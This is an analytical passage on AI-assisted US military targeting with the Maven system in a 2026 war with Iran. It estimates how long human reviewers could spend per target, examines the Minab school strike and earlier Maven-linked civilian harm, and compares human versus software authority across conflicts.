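Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, presented AI in March as an aid to human decisions, saying it sifted data so that "our leaders can cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) adds that Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper's account leaves people with formal authority over every strike, but their real authority depended on how much of the AI's work they could check.

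### How long anyone could look at a target

Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets. The table assumes that reviewers worked around the clock, did nothing else, and looked at each target once, on the day of the strike.

| People reviewing at any moment | Time per target on the first day (1,000 targets) | Time per target on an average day (342 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
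| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The first row would apply to a commander who insisted on approving every strike personally. Keeping ten reviewers on duty at all times would require a staff of 20 working 12-hour shifts. If each target also needed a lawyer's opinion, and lawyers were counted among the ten, each of the two reviewers would have about seven minutes per target on the first day.

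Planners could have reviewed the opening targets in the month before the war, since Iran's bases and air defences had been there for years. Ten people working around the clock for 30 days would have had about seven hours for each of 1,000 targets, so a fast day of bombing does not prove that the review was hurried. Hurried review is a greater concern for targets that the staff found during the war, although the pace of strikes slowed after the opening. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites a Cooper update that put the total at 5,500 targets around 11 March, or about 400 a day after the first day.

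Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had very little time to review intelligence. His account supports the shorter estimates, but he was not describing his own work in the campaign.

### Where the figure of 20 people comes from

A popular claim about how many people Maven replaces rests on figures that predate the Iran war. They come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Tech Brew applied the figures to Iran, writing that choosing targets took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that AI apparently reduced this to about 20 people in Iran, which would make the review times look even shorter.

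Probasco found that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 war that had more than 2,000. The research team interviewed participants and watched one exercise in June 2023, but the study doesn't publish the data behind the comparison or report how often either group picked the wrong target. The exercises ended with soldiers firing at practice targets. Real targets can hide, move into a school or be listed in an outdated file.

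So the claim is decent evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show how many people chose targets in Iran. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them presumably had nothing to do with choosing targets in Iran, but the number makes it unlikely that 20 people ran the campaign.

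Army leaders hoped Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. If 20 people split that work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Tech Brew also reports that in military tests up to 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may be much more accurate, but at those rates people would spend most of the 72 seconds correcting labels.

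### The school in Minab

An American missile hit the Minab school on the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, and a United Nations mission reported 157.

The Iranian school that was struck stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, takes these dates from Amnesty International's study of satellite images. American records did not reflect the change. Klare reports that Central Command preliminarily concluded that its maps did not show the school and that the site had been put on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was probably not the cause, and blamed human error.

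Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike on the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline presents AI as the main cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

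These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, software may have put the site on a list because of that record, and a person may then have approved it. Software without a correct record could hardly have identified the building as a school unless it had recent images and somebody had set it up to compare them. A slower process without AI would have started from the same bad record. The main question is whether an analyst with a few hours to spare would have noticed the wall, and nobody outside the Pentagon can answer it without the Pentagon's findings.

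If Bloomberg is right that Maven recommended the target at Minab, the choice counts as "approval only", because nothing public indicates that anyone checked whether the building was still military. This supports the advice view, but only for one target out of 13,000.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. So it kept using software to select targets despite the failure. A second program that looks for recent changes to a site could catch another mistake like the one at Minab. But if it draws on the same old records as the first program, it will confirm the first one's mistake. An experienced reviewer with a recent image would be a better safeguard, but it isn't clear whether Central Command gave reviewers more time.

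### Earlier strikes with Maven

Maven had been helping to find targets for more than eight years by then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, Barakat, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

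At Barisha, a person decided to fire, but software determined which targets were available, because the commander could not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. This authority is limited, but under the advice view it is the kind we would expect software to gain first.

The study focuses mainly on Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by American special forces. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and that there is no evidence AI reduced it. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the study relies on the date Maven arrived and cannot compare strikes with and without it.

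That is a serious limit, because other things changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, for example, President Trump had given commanders more freedom to attack. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes before the software arrives and harms civilians in four, then carries out 60 afterwards and harms civilians in 12. The number of strikes that harm civilians has tripled, but the rate is still one in five. The software might have made no difference, or it might have made the extra strikes possible. The finding that AI did not visibly reduce harm is therefore better supported than any claim that it caused more.

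Maven's integration lead called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. If so, the military tried out the software where mistakes would attract the least attention, much as the trading view would predict for people who don't bear the full consequences of their errors.

A force that doesn't record when it uses AI can't find out whether AI makes its choices better or worse. An American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, in February 2024. A military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether a particular strike had used AI. Airwars (2026), which reported this with The Independent, thought it was the first time the United States had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

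### A supplier's limits

Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted to rule out the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war, and in March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. A judge in San Francisco found one of the Pentagon's two legal designations unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September. By then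 the Pentagon had raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. The disputed limit on weapons concerned those that act alone, so it did not prevent Claude from ranking targets for people to approve, where software may have had more influence.

### Faster strikes and the aim of the war

Hitting 13,000 targets did not end the war. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that Central Command had nearly run out of designated targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Feldstein as explaining that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems produce as many good targets as possible but don't assess whether more strikes bring success. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla,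 2026) likewise argues that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

Cooper argues that the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Cooper and those who disagree with him are partly measuring different things. A count of destroyed launchers and factories is reasonable evidence that Iran had become weaker, but poor evidence that its government would stop fighting. AI isn't needed to explain the disappointing result, since American forces also had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam and ran into the same difficulty.

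People still decided the campaign's purpose and when to end it, which is consistent with all four predictions. However, software may have influenced those decisions through its assessments of strike damage. Maven could report within minutes what a strike had destroyed, while nothing could show as quickly whether Iran was closer to giving in. Leaders who see damage figures every morning may come to treat them as a measure of progress in the war. Feldstein's criticism suggests that this happened, but there is no public record of what the president's briefings contained.

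Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. That risk would apply to the aim of the war as much as to the targeting of a single building.

### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Gaza, officers' account | Gaza, army's account | Ukraine, terminal guidance | Russia's V2U, as reported | Iran |
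|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Limits | Person | Person | Person | Unknown | Person |
| Target choice | Approval only for junior militants | Person | Person | Software | Approval only at Minab, otherwise unknown |
| Plan | Person for the weapon, software for finding the home | Person | Person | Unknown | Software proposed, checks unknown |
| Commitment | Approval only for junior militants | Person | Person | Software | Person, relying on software's target and plan |
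| Execution | Person | Person | Person, then software | Software | Person, then the missile's own guidance |
| Assessment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Software for damage reports, checks unknown |
| Ending | Person | Person | Person | Unknown | Person |

Comparing target choice with execution best separates the advice view from the other three. According to the officers, software in Gaza had real authority over targets, while people flew the attacks. In Ukraine, people chose the targets and terminal guidance software flew the drone on its final approach. The most likely reason for the difference is how much the person could see. A drone pilot can see the tank, while an officer with a list of 37,000 names has a score and perhaps a voice recording for each.

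Iran falls between Gaza and Ukraine, and there is less evidence about it. An analyst using Maven can open the images behind a recommendation, and so has a better chance of catching a mistake than B. had. But that helps little without time to examine them, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people check less when a task is hard. Iran would look much more like Gaza if staff approved most of the first day's targets in minutes, and more like an ordinary air campaign with faster administration if those targets had gone through weeks of review.

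Software took over the decision to commit to a strike only in the V2U drone, because operators lost contact with it. Time was less pressing in the bombing campaigns in Gaza and Iran. Iran's mobile missile launchers had to be hit quickly, but strikes on its factories and headquarters could wait, as could strikes on most of the houses in Gaza. Commanders in both campaigns chose a pace that their staffs could keep up only with software, so they were partly responsible for the shortage of time.
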